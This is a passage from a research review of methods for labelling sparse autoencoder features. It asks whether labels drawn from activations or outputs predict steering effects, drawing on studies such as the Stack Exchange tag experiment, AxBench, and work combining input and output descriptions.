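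For each post, they computed the share of tokens on which a feature was active. If this share was above a threshold τ, they counted the feature as predicting the tag. They then scored each pair of feature and tag by a calibrated F1:

score = max over τ of 2TP / (2TP + w × FP + FN)

w = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

TP is the number of tagged posts the feature picks out, FP is the number of untagged posts it picks out, and FN is the number of tagged posts it misses. π is the share of posts with the tag, and π₀ is a constant set to 0.001. With w = 1, the formula would give an ordinary F1 score.

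Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are tagged "baseball", so w is about 10. At a low threshold, a feature picks out 80 of the tagged posts and 20 others. At a higher threshold, it picks out 60 tagged posts and two others. The ordinary F1 is higher at the low threshold (0.80 vs. 0.74), but the calibrated F1 is much higher at the high one (0.67 vs. 0.42). The calibrated F1 therefore gives higher scores to features that are active through much of a post when baseball is the main topic and rarely reach that level elsewhere. Jørgensen and Hansen wanted this because people often don't tag topics they mention only briefly. The calibration may not be essential, since the ordinary F1 also seemed to work well in a later run.

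The researchers ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, dropped features with output scores below 0.001, and kept the 50 best pairs. They then clamped each feature at 20 strengths, from 100 to 575, while the model answered 20 instructions, and rated the answers with AxBench's method.

On several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. On the concept rating alone, they came close to prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen also steered 100 random features and rated them against their Neuronpedia labels. Those scores were about as low as in AxBench, so the improvement did not come from a more lenient judge or easier instructions.

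Some steered answers were useful as well as on topic. With the "alcohol" feature raised, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. With the "dinosaur" feature raised, it suggested "Dino Academy" as the name of a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school.

Dropping the output-score filter reduced performance only modestly. Without it, the choice of features and labels depended only on when the features were active. Jørgensen and Hansen call this result surprising.

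The selected features still steered better than random features when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels, even without the filter. Part of the improvement therefore came from choosing better features rather than from changing their labels.

### Limits of the tag experiment

Even if the 50 best matches for each of the 11 forums were all different features, they would make up less than 0.5% of the SAE's roughly 131,000 features. The experiment shows that features with the best activation-based labels can have effects that match them, but it doesn't show how reliable the typical label is.

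The selection also used some information about effects. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned π₀ and the minimum number of posts by steering features at layer 32 and checking the concept ratings on seven of the forums. This tuning probably explains little of the result, because they tuned only two settings and the improvement extended to layer 17, which they had kept out of the tuning.

The match with LoRA is less impressive than it sounds because the LoRA scores come from AxBench, which used different concepts and layers. Tags such as "baseball" are simpler than many Neuronpedia labels, and prompting also scored higher on them, so LoRA probably would have too. The comparison with prompting is fairer because both methods used the same tags and instructions. Prompting had the higher overall score, partly because steering tends to damage the text.

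Wu and colleagues chose a separate steering strength for each concept in AxBench, and Jørgensen and Hansen did the same for each feature, so this can't explain the gap, although Jørgensen and Hansen describe AxBench as using one strength for all features. Wu and colleagues based each choice on five instructions, while Jørgensen and Hansen used 15, which should make a bad choice less likely. In both studies, the label could at best predict the topic of the steered text, and finding a strength that worked still required steering the feature.

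The judge may have missed some successes. It gave no credit to the "ornithology" feature for a biography that described Walt Disney as a "mousey-looking bird", or to the "Spain" feature for a code comment in Spanish.

Sparsity doesn't seem to explain the good results. Wang and colleagues found the strongest association between interpretability and steering among the sparsest SAEs, but Jørgensen and Hansen got similar results from sparser and less sparse versions of the Gemma SAEs.

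A more serious concern is that the same method did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with Llama Scope's features. This may be because Llama Scope's encoder and decoder directions are much less similar to each other than those in Gemma's SAEs. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that ordinary activation-based labels predicted effects unusually well for residual features in the base version of this Llama model. The failure may therefore have more to do with the steering method than with the labels.

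### Peak activation and activation frequency

Wu and colleagues chose features using activations on labelled texts, as did Jørgensen and Hansen, but only Jørgensen and Hansen found features that steered well. One reason may be that Wu and colleagues' benchmark, AxBench, fixed the concepts in advance. They had to pick a feature for every concept, even if the SAE had no good one. Jørgensen and Hansen could search all combinations of features and tags and keep only the best.

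The two studies also measured activation differently. Wu and colleagues used each feature's peak activation in a text, so a feature that activates only on the word "baseball" could detect the topic almost perfectly. Even at their lowest threshold, Jørgensen and Hansen required a feature to be active on 5% of a post's tokens, which would exclude most features of this kind. Their method favours features that stay active throughout a discussion of baseball, including just before a baseball word is likely to appear, and these are more likely to influence what the model writes about. Neither study tested this explanation, but it fits the earlier finding that many features which activate on a particular word do not promote that word.

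Selecting groups of features by their activations can also be an effective way to steer a model. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) compared four methods that rank features by how differently they activate on desired and undesired outputs. Each method adds many features together, weighted by their average activations. Without steering, Llama 2 7B succeeded on a sentiment task 38% of the time. The four methods raised this to between 45% and 66%, compared with 45% and 48% for two steering methods that don't use SAEs. In Gemma 2 2B, the four methods did about as well as the better non-SAE method on a task where the prompt conflicts with the model's knowledge, and mostly better on sentiment and on avoiding toxic text.

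This result supports using activation data, but it is weak evidence on whether a label predicts the effect of a single feature. The weighted sum is close to the average difference between the SAE's reconstructions of desired and undesired outputs, so it could steer well even if some of the individual features did nothing useful.

The exact ranking was also not very reliable. The researchers kept the 50 top-ranked features and replaced the next 50 with features drawn at random from those ranked 50th to 150th. Some of the 32 sets made this way steered better than the original top 100. A few would probably do so by chance, but performance also stopped improving, and sometimes fell, as the methods added more features.

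### Stop signs and braking

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) studied a model that plans a car's path from camera images. This gave them more control than a language model would, because it is hard to change one concept in a text while keeping everything else the same. They edited the images to turn a green light red or add a stop sign or a pedestrian, and kept the car's past motion and intended route fixed. They recorded how much each SAE feature's activation changed, then raised the feature directly and measured the change in planned braking.

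Among the features that responded most to the edits, those that became more active when there was a new reason to stop also tended to increase braking. The visual response and the braking effect had the same direction in 61% of cases, and their correlation was 0.172. This agreement is real but weak, since the correlation accounts for only about 3% of the variation. Chance agreement could also be higher than 50%. For example, if 70% of the visual responses and 70% of the braking effects were positive, their directions would match 58% of the time even if the two were unrelated.

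Activations predicted effects better when the researchers compared them with the model's own plans. They measured how strongly each feature's activation correlated with braking across unedited scenes, then compared this with the effect of raising the feature. Across 270 features, the correlation between these two measures was 0.434 for braking and 0.686 for sideways movement, but −0.289 for path curvature. The sideways result may depend on a few extreme features, because the rank correlation was only 0.349. Still, people could probably get more from activation data by recording what the model does when a feature is active, as well as what it is responding to.

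The feature that most reliably increased braking belongs to a group that is most active when the car is driving straight at high speed. Someone who labelled the feature from those scenes might wrongly expect it to keep the car moving fast. It may instead help the model slow down from high speed, but one couldn't infer this from the scenes alone.

The researchers measured the car's planned paths but did not test how it would behave while following them. Some edited images were also unrealistic, including one in which adding a stop sign made parked cars disappear.

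### Predicting side effects before steering

Even if a label gives the right topic, a feature may behave differently from one prompt to the next or disturb unrelated parts of the model. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (June 2026) measures both problems for 300 features in each of four models. It defines stability as

stability = average over contexts of |cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)|

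where Δᵢ is the change in the logits in context i and Δ̄ is the average change. A value of 1 means that steering always changes the logits along the same line. Side effects are the number of later SAE features that change noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the logits.

A regression predicted both stability and the number of later features affected from measurements that don't require steering, such as how close a feature's decoder direction is to those of other features, how often the feature is active alongside them, and how strongly it directly affects the logits. On held-out features, the rank correlation between predicted and measured values ranged from 0.40 to 0.59 for a version of stability that also counts reversals of direction, and from 0.38 to 0.63 for the number of later features affected.

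The next test used the predictions to choose features that should steer cleanly and others that should not, and steered both groups on new text:

| Model | Stability, clean group | Stability, other group | Side effects, clean group | Side effects, other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.486 | 4.010 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.682* | 0.707* |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174* | 0.214* | 0.433 | 0.450 |
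| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220* | 0.212* | 0.209 | 0.281 |

An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant. Only GPT-2 improved on both measures, and its reduction in side effects was not significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. In Llama, side effects fell by about a quarter, but even the cleaner features had a stability of only 0.22, so the effect of steering still depended heavily on context.

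These predictions concern how cleanly a feature will steer, not which topic it will promote, so they could complement a label but not replace it. They are also only limited evidence that activation data predicts effects, because predictions based only on how often or how strongly a feature activates were clearly worse, and the best single predictors came from the weights of the model and the SAE.

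The method may also be less useful for strong steering. The main tests added one unit of the decoder direction, a small change that a linear approximation can predict fairly well. In GPT-2, the advantage in side effects shrank when the steering strength doubled.

### Are the labels at fault?

Jørgensen and Hansen's results suggest a narrower criticism of activation-based labels. Activation data might be a good guide to effects, and the labels might fail because people write them from a few top examples and apply them to features nobody has selected. Huang and colleagues' neuron experiment fits this view, since neurons chosen by measured activation controlled the model's answers much better than neurons chosen by their labels.

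This explanation seems incomplete. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that even a label that describes a feature's inputs well often fails to describe its effects. They built an AI agent that writes separate descriptions of a feature's inputs and effects, then tests and revises them. To pass, an input description had to predict both texts that activate the feature and similar texts that don't. Among features with reliable descriptions of both kinds, 70.7% had inputs and effects with different meanings.

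Some of these differences might not mislead anyone. For example, a feature that activates on text about cats and promotes "cute" would count as different, although a person might guess the effect from the label. But the figure makes it unlikely that better descriptions of inputs would be enough to predict effects. Other results support this. In AxBench, choosing features that detected the concept much better did not improve steering, and the better neuron labels tested by Gur-Arieh and colleagues hardly improved predictions of effects.

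The narrower criticism is therefore only partly right. Poor labels and a lack of selection explain some of the failures, and activation data can identify features with predictable effects when researchers can keep only the best matches. It is much less clear whether activation data can predict the effect of a feature chosen in advance. To test this, researchers could score a random sample of features against the Stack Exchange tags, steer all of them, and check whether better matches predict higher concept ratings.

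## Whether combining input and output descriptions gives better labels

If activating texts leave out what a feature does, one remedy is to also show the explainer model evidence of the feature's effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues concluded that combining the two kinds of evidence works best on both their input test and their output test. Their results support this well for Gemma 2 2B but less well for the other models.

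### Two ways to combine

In the first approach, the explainer receives raw data from two or three sources in one prompt. One source is the five sentences that activate the feature most, with the activation on each token. The other two, listed after these sentences, are tokens from vocabulary projection and tokens from token change. The explainer then describes in one or two sentences what triggers the feature and what the feature does once triggered. The researchers tried all three sources together and each possible pair, including the pair without activating sentences.

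The second approach joins finished descriptions end to end. For the Gemma feature with the label about political events, the result has 47 words, six from the activation-based label and the rest from the two output-based descriptions. The researchers also had a language model summarise the separate descriptions, but the summaries did worse on both tests.

The table shows the percentage of descriptions combining all three sources that passed each test. The figures in brackets are differences from the best single-source description of the same features.

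| Features | Input: raw data | Input: joined | Output: raw data | Output: joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual SAEs | 66.6 (+10.0) | 57.7 (+1.1) | 64.9 (+8.4) | 66.9 (+10.4) |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP SAEs | 55.7 (+5.3) | 31.6 (−18.8) | 48.7 (+8.4) | 49.9 (+9.6) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual SAEs | 36.0 (+5.7) | 28.5 (−1.8) | 71.2 (−0.8) | 75.4 (+3.4) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP SAEs | 62.7 (+6.3) | 39.1 (−17.3) | 51.6 (−1.5) | 55.5 (+2.4) |
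| GPT-2 small, residual SAEs | 60.4 (+16.0) | 42.4 (−2.0) | 47.2 (+3.1) | 46.9 (+2.8) |
| GPT-2 small, MLP SAEs | 50.2 (+10.5) | 24.4 (−15.3) | 37.1 (−1.2) | 37.2 (−1.1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 86.2 (−3.6) | 84.9 (−4.9) | 41.8 (−4.0) | 44.6 (−1.2) |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues report a gain of 6 to 10 points for Gemma on both tests, but that range requires picking the best combination separately for each test. The best single description for both tests uses the raw data from all three sources. It gained 5 to 10 points on inputs and 8.4 on effects, which is still a large improvement. After the earlier correction for lucky guesses, the share of Gemma's residual features with a label that helps the judge rises from about 24% for activation-based labels to 47%.

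In the other models, combining the raw data improved the input score for every group of SAE features. On the output test, no combination gained more than 3.4 points over the best single source, and the confidence intervals always overlapped.

For the Llama neurons, combining input and output descriptions didn't beat the best single source on either test. The improved activation-based labels (MaxAct++) scored highest on the input test, at 89.8%, probably because Transluce had selected them for how well they predict activations. On the output test, the raw-data combination scored 4 points below vocabulary projection alone. A better combined description would have been particularly useful for these neurons, because their activation-based labels barely beat chance at predicting effects.

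Combining descriptions looks better when compared with the activation-based labels that people already use. On the output test, the raw-data combination scored 14 to 16 points higher than those labels for Gemma's features and 5 points higher for the neurons. For the other groups, the difference was between −0.6 and +3.1 points.

### Why the two formats did well on different tests

The raw-data descriptions did better on inputs, and the joined ones usually did better on effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that length may explain the difference. A longer description could give the model that writes the test sentences more chances to include an activating token, while a concise one could be easier to match to steered text.

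This explanation seems to get the lengths backwards. The explainer had to fit the raw data into one or two sentences, whereas joining three descriptions produces a longer text, which did better on effects.

A more likely reason is that the raw-data prompt requires the explainer to separate the trigger from the effect. In the input test, Gemini writes sentences using the description's own words. If the description makes clear which part is the trigger, Gemini can write about that part. A joined description only lists three statements, so Gemini may write about weekends for a feature that activates on political events. For Gemma's MLP features, the three separate descriptions passed the input test 31.2% of the time on average and the joined ones 31.6%, about what we would expect if Gemini picked one of the three statements at random.

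This confusion lowers scores less on the output test. The judge only has to pick the set of texts that best fits the description, so it can ignore a statement that fits none of the sets, and a joined description keeps all the promoted words that its parts mention.

### Better information or more words

A longer description doesn't necessarily do better on the output test, because irrelevant words could just as easily match the texts from the two random features. But more words about the feature's outputs could help the judge even if the description added nothing about inputs.

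For Gemma's residual features, the best single source scored 56.5% on the output test. Vocabulary projection and token change, which both work without activating texts, scored 63.0% together, and adding activating texts raised the score to 64.9%. The pair therefore accounted for 6.5 of the 8.4 points gained, and for 6.3 of 8.4 for Gemma's MLP features. Most of the improvement in predicting effects seems to come from having two kinds of evidence about outputs rather than from combining inputs with outputs.

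Adding activating texts to vocabulary projection sometimes lowered the output score. It fell from 56.5% to 52.0% for Gemma's residual features and from 45.8% to 40.7% for the Llama neurons. The explainer had only a sentence or two, so it may have had to drop some of the promoted words to make room for the trigger. But adding the texts raised the score for Llama's residual features from 64.2% to 68.9%.

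The gains on the input test are harder to explain, because output tokens carry so little information about inputs. For GPT-2's MLP features, descriptions based on output tokens alone passed the input test only about 6% of the time, yet adding either list of output tokens to the activating texts raised the score from 39.7% to about 51%. The tokens may help the explainer choose between plausible readings of the activating texts. Or the new prompt may lead to longer or more specific descriptions whatever tokens it contains.

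The whole gain from combining descriptions of Gemma's residual SAE features might come from a few extra words that happen to activate the feature. Suppose the five unrelated sentences never activate the feature, so a description passes if at least one of the five sentences written to match the description activates it. If each matching sentence has an independent 15% chance of doing so, the description passes with probability 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. At 20% per sentence, it passes about 67% of the time. These are almost exactly the scores before and after combining.

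The published comparisons omit two useful controls. One would use the same prompt with output tokens from a different feature. If the input scores still rose, the prompt's format would explain the increase. The other would compare descriptions of equal length.

The graduate students rated the raw-data combination best on both inputs and effects for Gemma's features, which is some evidence that the gains are real. A person is less likely than the input test to score a description highly because of one word that happens to fit. But the students may also have preferred descriptions that mentioned more things, and they judged inputs using the same data the explainer had used to write the descriptions.

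### Finding inputs from output tokens

Output tokens can sometimes reveal what activates a feature when nobody has found an activating text. Researchers call a feature dead if it never activates on the texts they have collected, and up to 29% of features in some of Gemma's SAEs are dead by this definition. Vocabulary projection and token change still work for these features.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 dead features from Gemma 2 2B, split evenly across its layers and between MLP and residual SAEs. They made 1,600 prompts for each feature. Gemini wrote 150 of these as sentences based on the feature's output-based descriptions. The other 1,450 were sequences of up to 32 tokens, drawn from the tokens the feature most promotes or suppresses.

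Of the 1,850 features in the sample, 576 (31%) activated on at least one prompt. These were 85 MLP features and 491 residual features. (The paper gives the residual share as 62%, but 491 would be 53% if the sample was split equally between the two types.) Prompts with a single token after the beginning-of-text marker accounted for 423 of the 576, and Gemini's sentences accounted for 70.

In one case, vocabulary projection suggested that a feature in layer 23 was about gaming, players and game mechanics. A phrase about player agency and branching narratives activated it, and steering with it made the model write about game balance and a new version of a football game. The description drawn from the output tokens therefore fits both the text that activated the feature and the text that steering produced.

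The difference between the two kinds of SAE also makes sense. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for input and output tokens, so feeding it a token that a residual feature promotes often activates that feature. An MLP feature's decoder direction represents what the feed-forward network adds, which may have little to do with the network's input.

However, the experiment has no comparison with prompts made from randomly chosen tokens, and with 1,600 attempts per feature, a prompt could easily activate one by chance. Many of the features may also have been rarely active rather than dead. Neuronpedia's sample contains 25,000 passages of 128 tokens, or 3.2 million tokens, so a feature for an uncommon word could easily never activate in it. A single token at the start of a text is also an unusual input, so it may activate a feature without showing what the feature responds to in ordinary writing.

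### Comparisons by other researchers

Two other groups compared labels based on combined evidence with labels based on one source. Neither found a clear advantage to combining evidence, but their tests were unlikely to show one.

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, studied transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to predict a feed-forward network's output from its input. For their first method, they used the model's weights to list tokens that should activate a feature, then ran the model and kept only those that did. They tested these lists with and without the tokens the feature promotes.

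Their second method takes texts that activate the feature and picks out the earlier tokens that contributed to the activation through attention. An explainer then writes a description from this pattern. A fuller version also includes whichever of the next 15 tokens generated by the model the feature helped to produce.

One feature in layer 21 of Gemma 2 2B shows why adding output descriptions to labels could be useful. It activates on the word "on" and certain verbs, but its main effect is to produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". A label that described only the inputs would miss most of what the feature does.

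Golimblevskaia and colleagues scored all the descriptions with FADE. Its faithfulness score, which measures effects on the output, was low for every method, including the activation-based labels used for comparison, and rose only in later layers. The researchers attributed the low scores to redundancy, since changing one transcoder feature rarely has a large effect. If they are right, even a perfect description of the effect would get a low score. The result doesn't support combining input and output descriptions, but it isn't strong evidence against it.

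Parkhamchuk and Payne, from the autumn 2025 cohort of the SPAR programme, built an AI agent that could look at activating texts and promoted tokens, write its own test sentences and steer the model. They compared its labels with those from Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling library, which uses only activating texts. On 27 features in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the agent averaged 81.6% and Delphi averaged 83.8%. Each scored higher than the other on 13 features.

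All the scores in this average measure how well a label matches activating texts, so information about effects could improve them only by accident. Consistent with this, the agent rarely used the steering tool, and in one run it rephrased a label 45 times trying to get a 2% higher score, without investigating the feature further.

Experts who wrote labels by hand, with access to steering, averaged only 67.6%. One expert wrote that a feature anticipates a next token related to applications. This label scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the feature's inputs scored 85.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the expert's label better because it identifies the mechanism.

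They also read Delphi's labels for the SAE's first 50 features and judged that seven were better described by their outputs, which the labels had missed. This was their own judgement on a small sample from a late layer. Still, the experiment shows that giving an explainer evidence about effects may not help if the score it tries to raise depends only on inputs.

### Systems that use both without testing the combination

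Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, label groups of neurons that work together on a task. For each neuron, they estimate how much every earlier token contributed to its activation m, and how much the neuron contributed to the logit ℓ of each of the model's top five next tokens:

input attributionᵢ = xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ

output contributionⱼ = m · ∂ℓⱼ/∂m

Here xᵢ is the input vector of token i. One explainer writes several candidate descriptions of the inputs, and another does the same for the outputs. A simulator then uses each candidate to predict the attributions or contributions. Claude Opus 4.6 summarises the input description and the output description that gave the best predictions in a short label.

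The separate descriptions were good by this measure. For eight groups of neurons involved in naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the automated descriptions had an average correlation with the true values of 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs. An expert's descriptions scored 0.78 for inputs and 0.65 for outputs.

Arora and colleagues did not compare the final labels with labels from one source, but they did change the groups of neurons. Their second task used a prompt that sometimes gets Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give harmful advice about taking pills. Without any intervention, 28% of replies were harmful. The table shows what happened when they set five of the 20 groups to zero or doubled their activations:

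| Combined label | Harmful replies, set to zero | Harmful replies, doubled |
|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first label is a good guide, since removing a group that redirects the model towards safety should make harmful replies more common. But "medication safety deflection" implies the same effect, and removing that group eliminated harmful replies. Removing "unsafe pill advice framing" should have reduced harmful replies but doubled them. This may be because the output descriptions cover only the first token of the reply, while the harm depends on the whole reply. Each figure also comes from just 50 replies. Even so, a label based on both inputs and outputs can be wrong about the direction of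 an effect.

Other projects have adopted parts of the idea. One of Neuronpedia's labelling methods adds promoted tokens to the activating texts. *not all features are created equal* proposes sorting features before labelling them, by whether the clearest pattern is in the active token, the text before or after it, or the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. The explainer could then use the most informative source for each feature. This may avoid the crowding that seems to have hurt some of the combined descriptions, but if a feature has a clear trigger and a different, equally clear effect, its label would omit one of them.

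Neuronpedia also offers labels from natural language autoencoders, Anthropic's tools for translating a model's internal vectors into ordinary text. In a trial on 40 features of Gemma 3 27B, labels based on these translations scored about the same as labels based on activating texts, and both scored close to chance. The trial measured only how well labels matched activating texts, and it used the translations in place of activating texts instead of combining the two.

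### Explainers trained on the results of interventions

An explainer could also learn about effects from examples of interventions. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict the effect of changing part of a model's internal state. For example, the model being explained might process "Paris is the capital of" with the vector for one token replaced by the corresponding vector from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer receives the replacement vector and predicts whether the model's answer changes and, if so, to what.

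Qwen3-8B learned to describe the effects of interventions on itself, and its answers were exactly correct in 64.0% of cases. A Llama model with the same training reached 54.1%, and Qwen without the training reached only 5.0%. Always predicting no change would not have produced the 64%, because the researchers balanced the examples so that about half the interventions changed the answer. Language models can learn to describe the effects of interventions fairly well, at least for simple factual prompts.

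These interventions replace a whole internal vector across a block of layers, a much larger change than steering with one feature. Li and colleagues also trained a separate explainer on Neuronpedia's labels to describe only what activates an SAE feature. They did not train one to describe both a feature's triggers and its effects, so their results don't show whether learning from interventions would improve feature labels.
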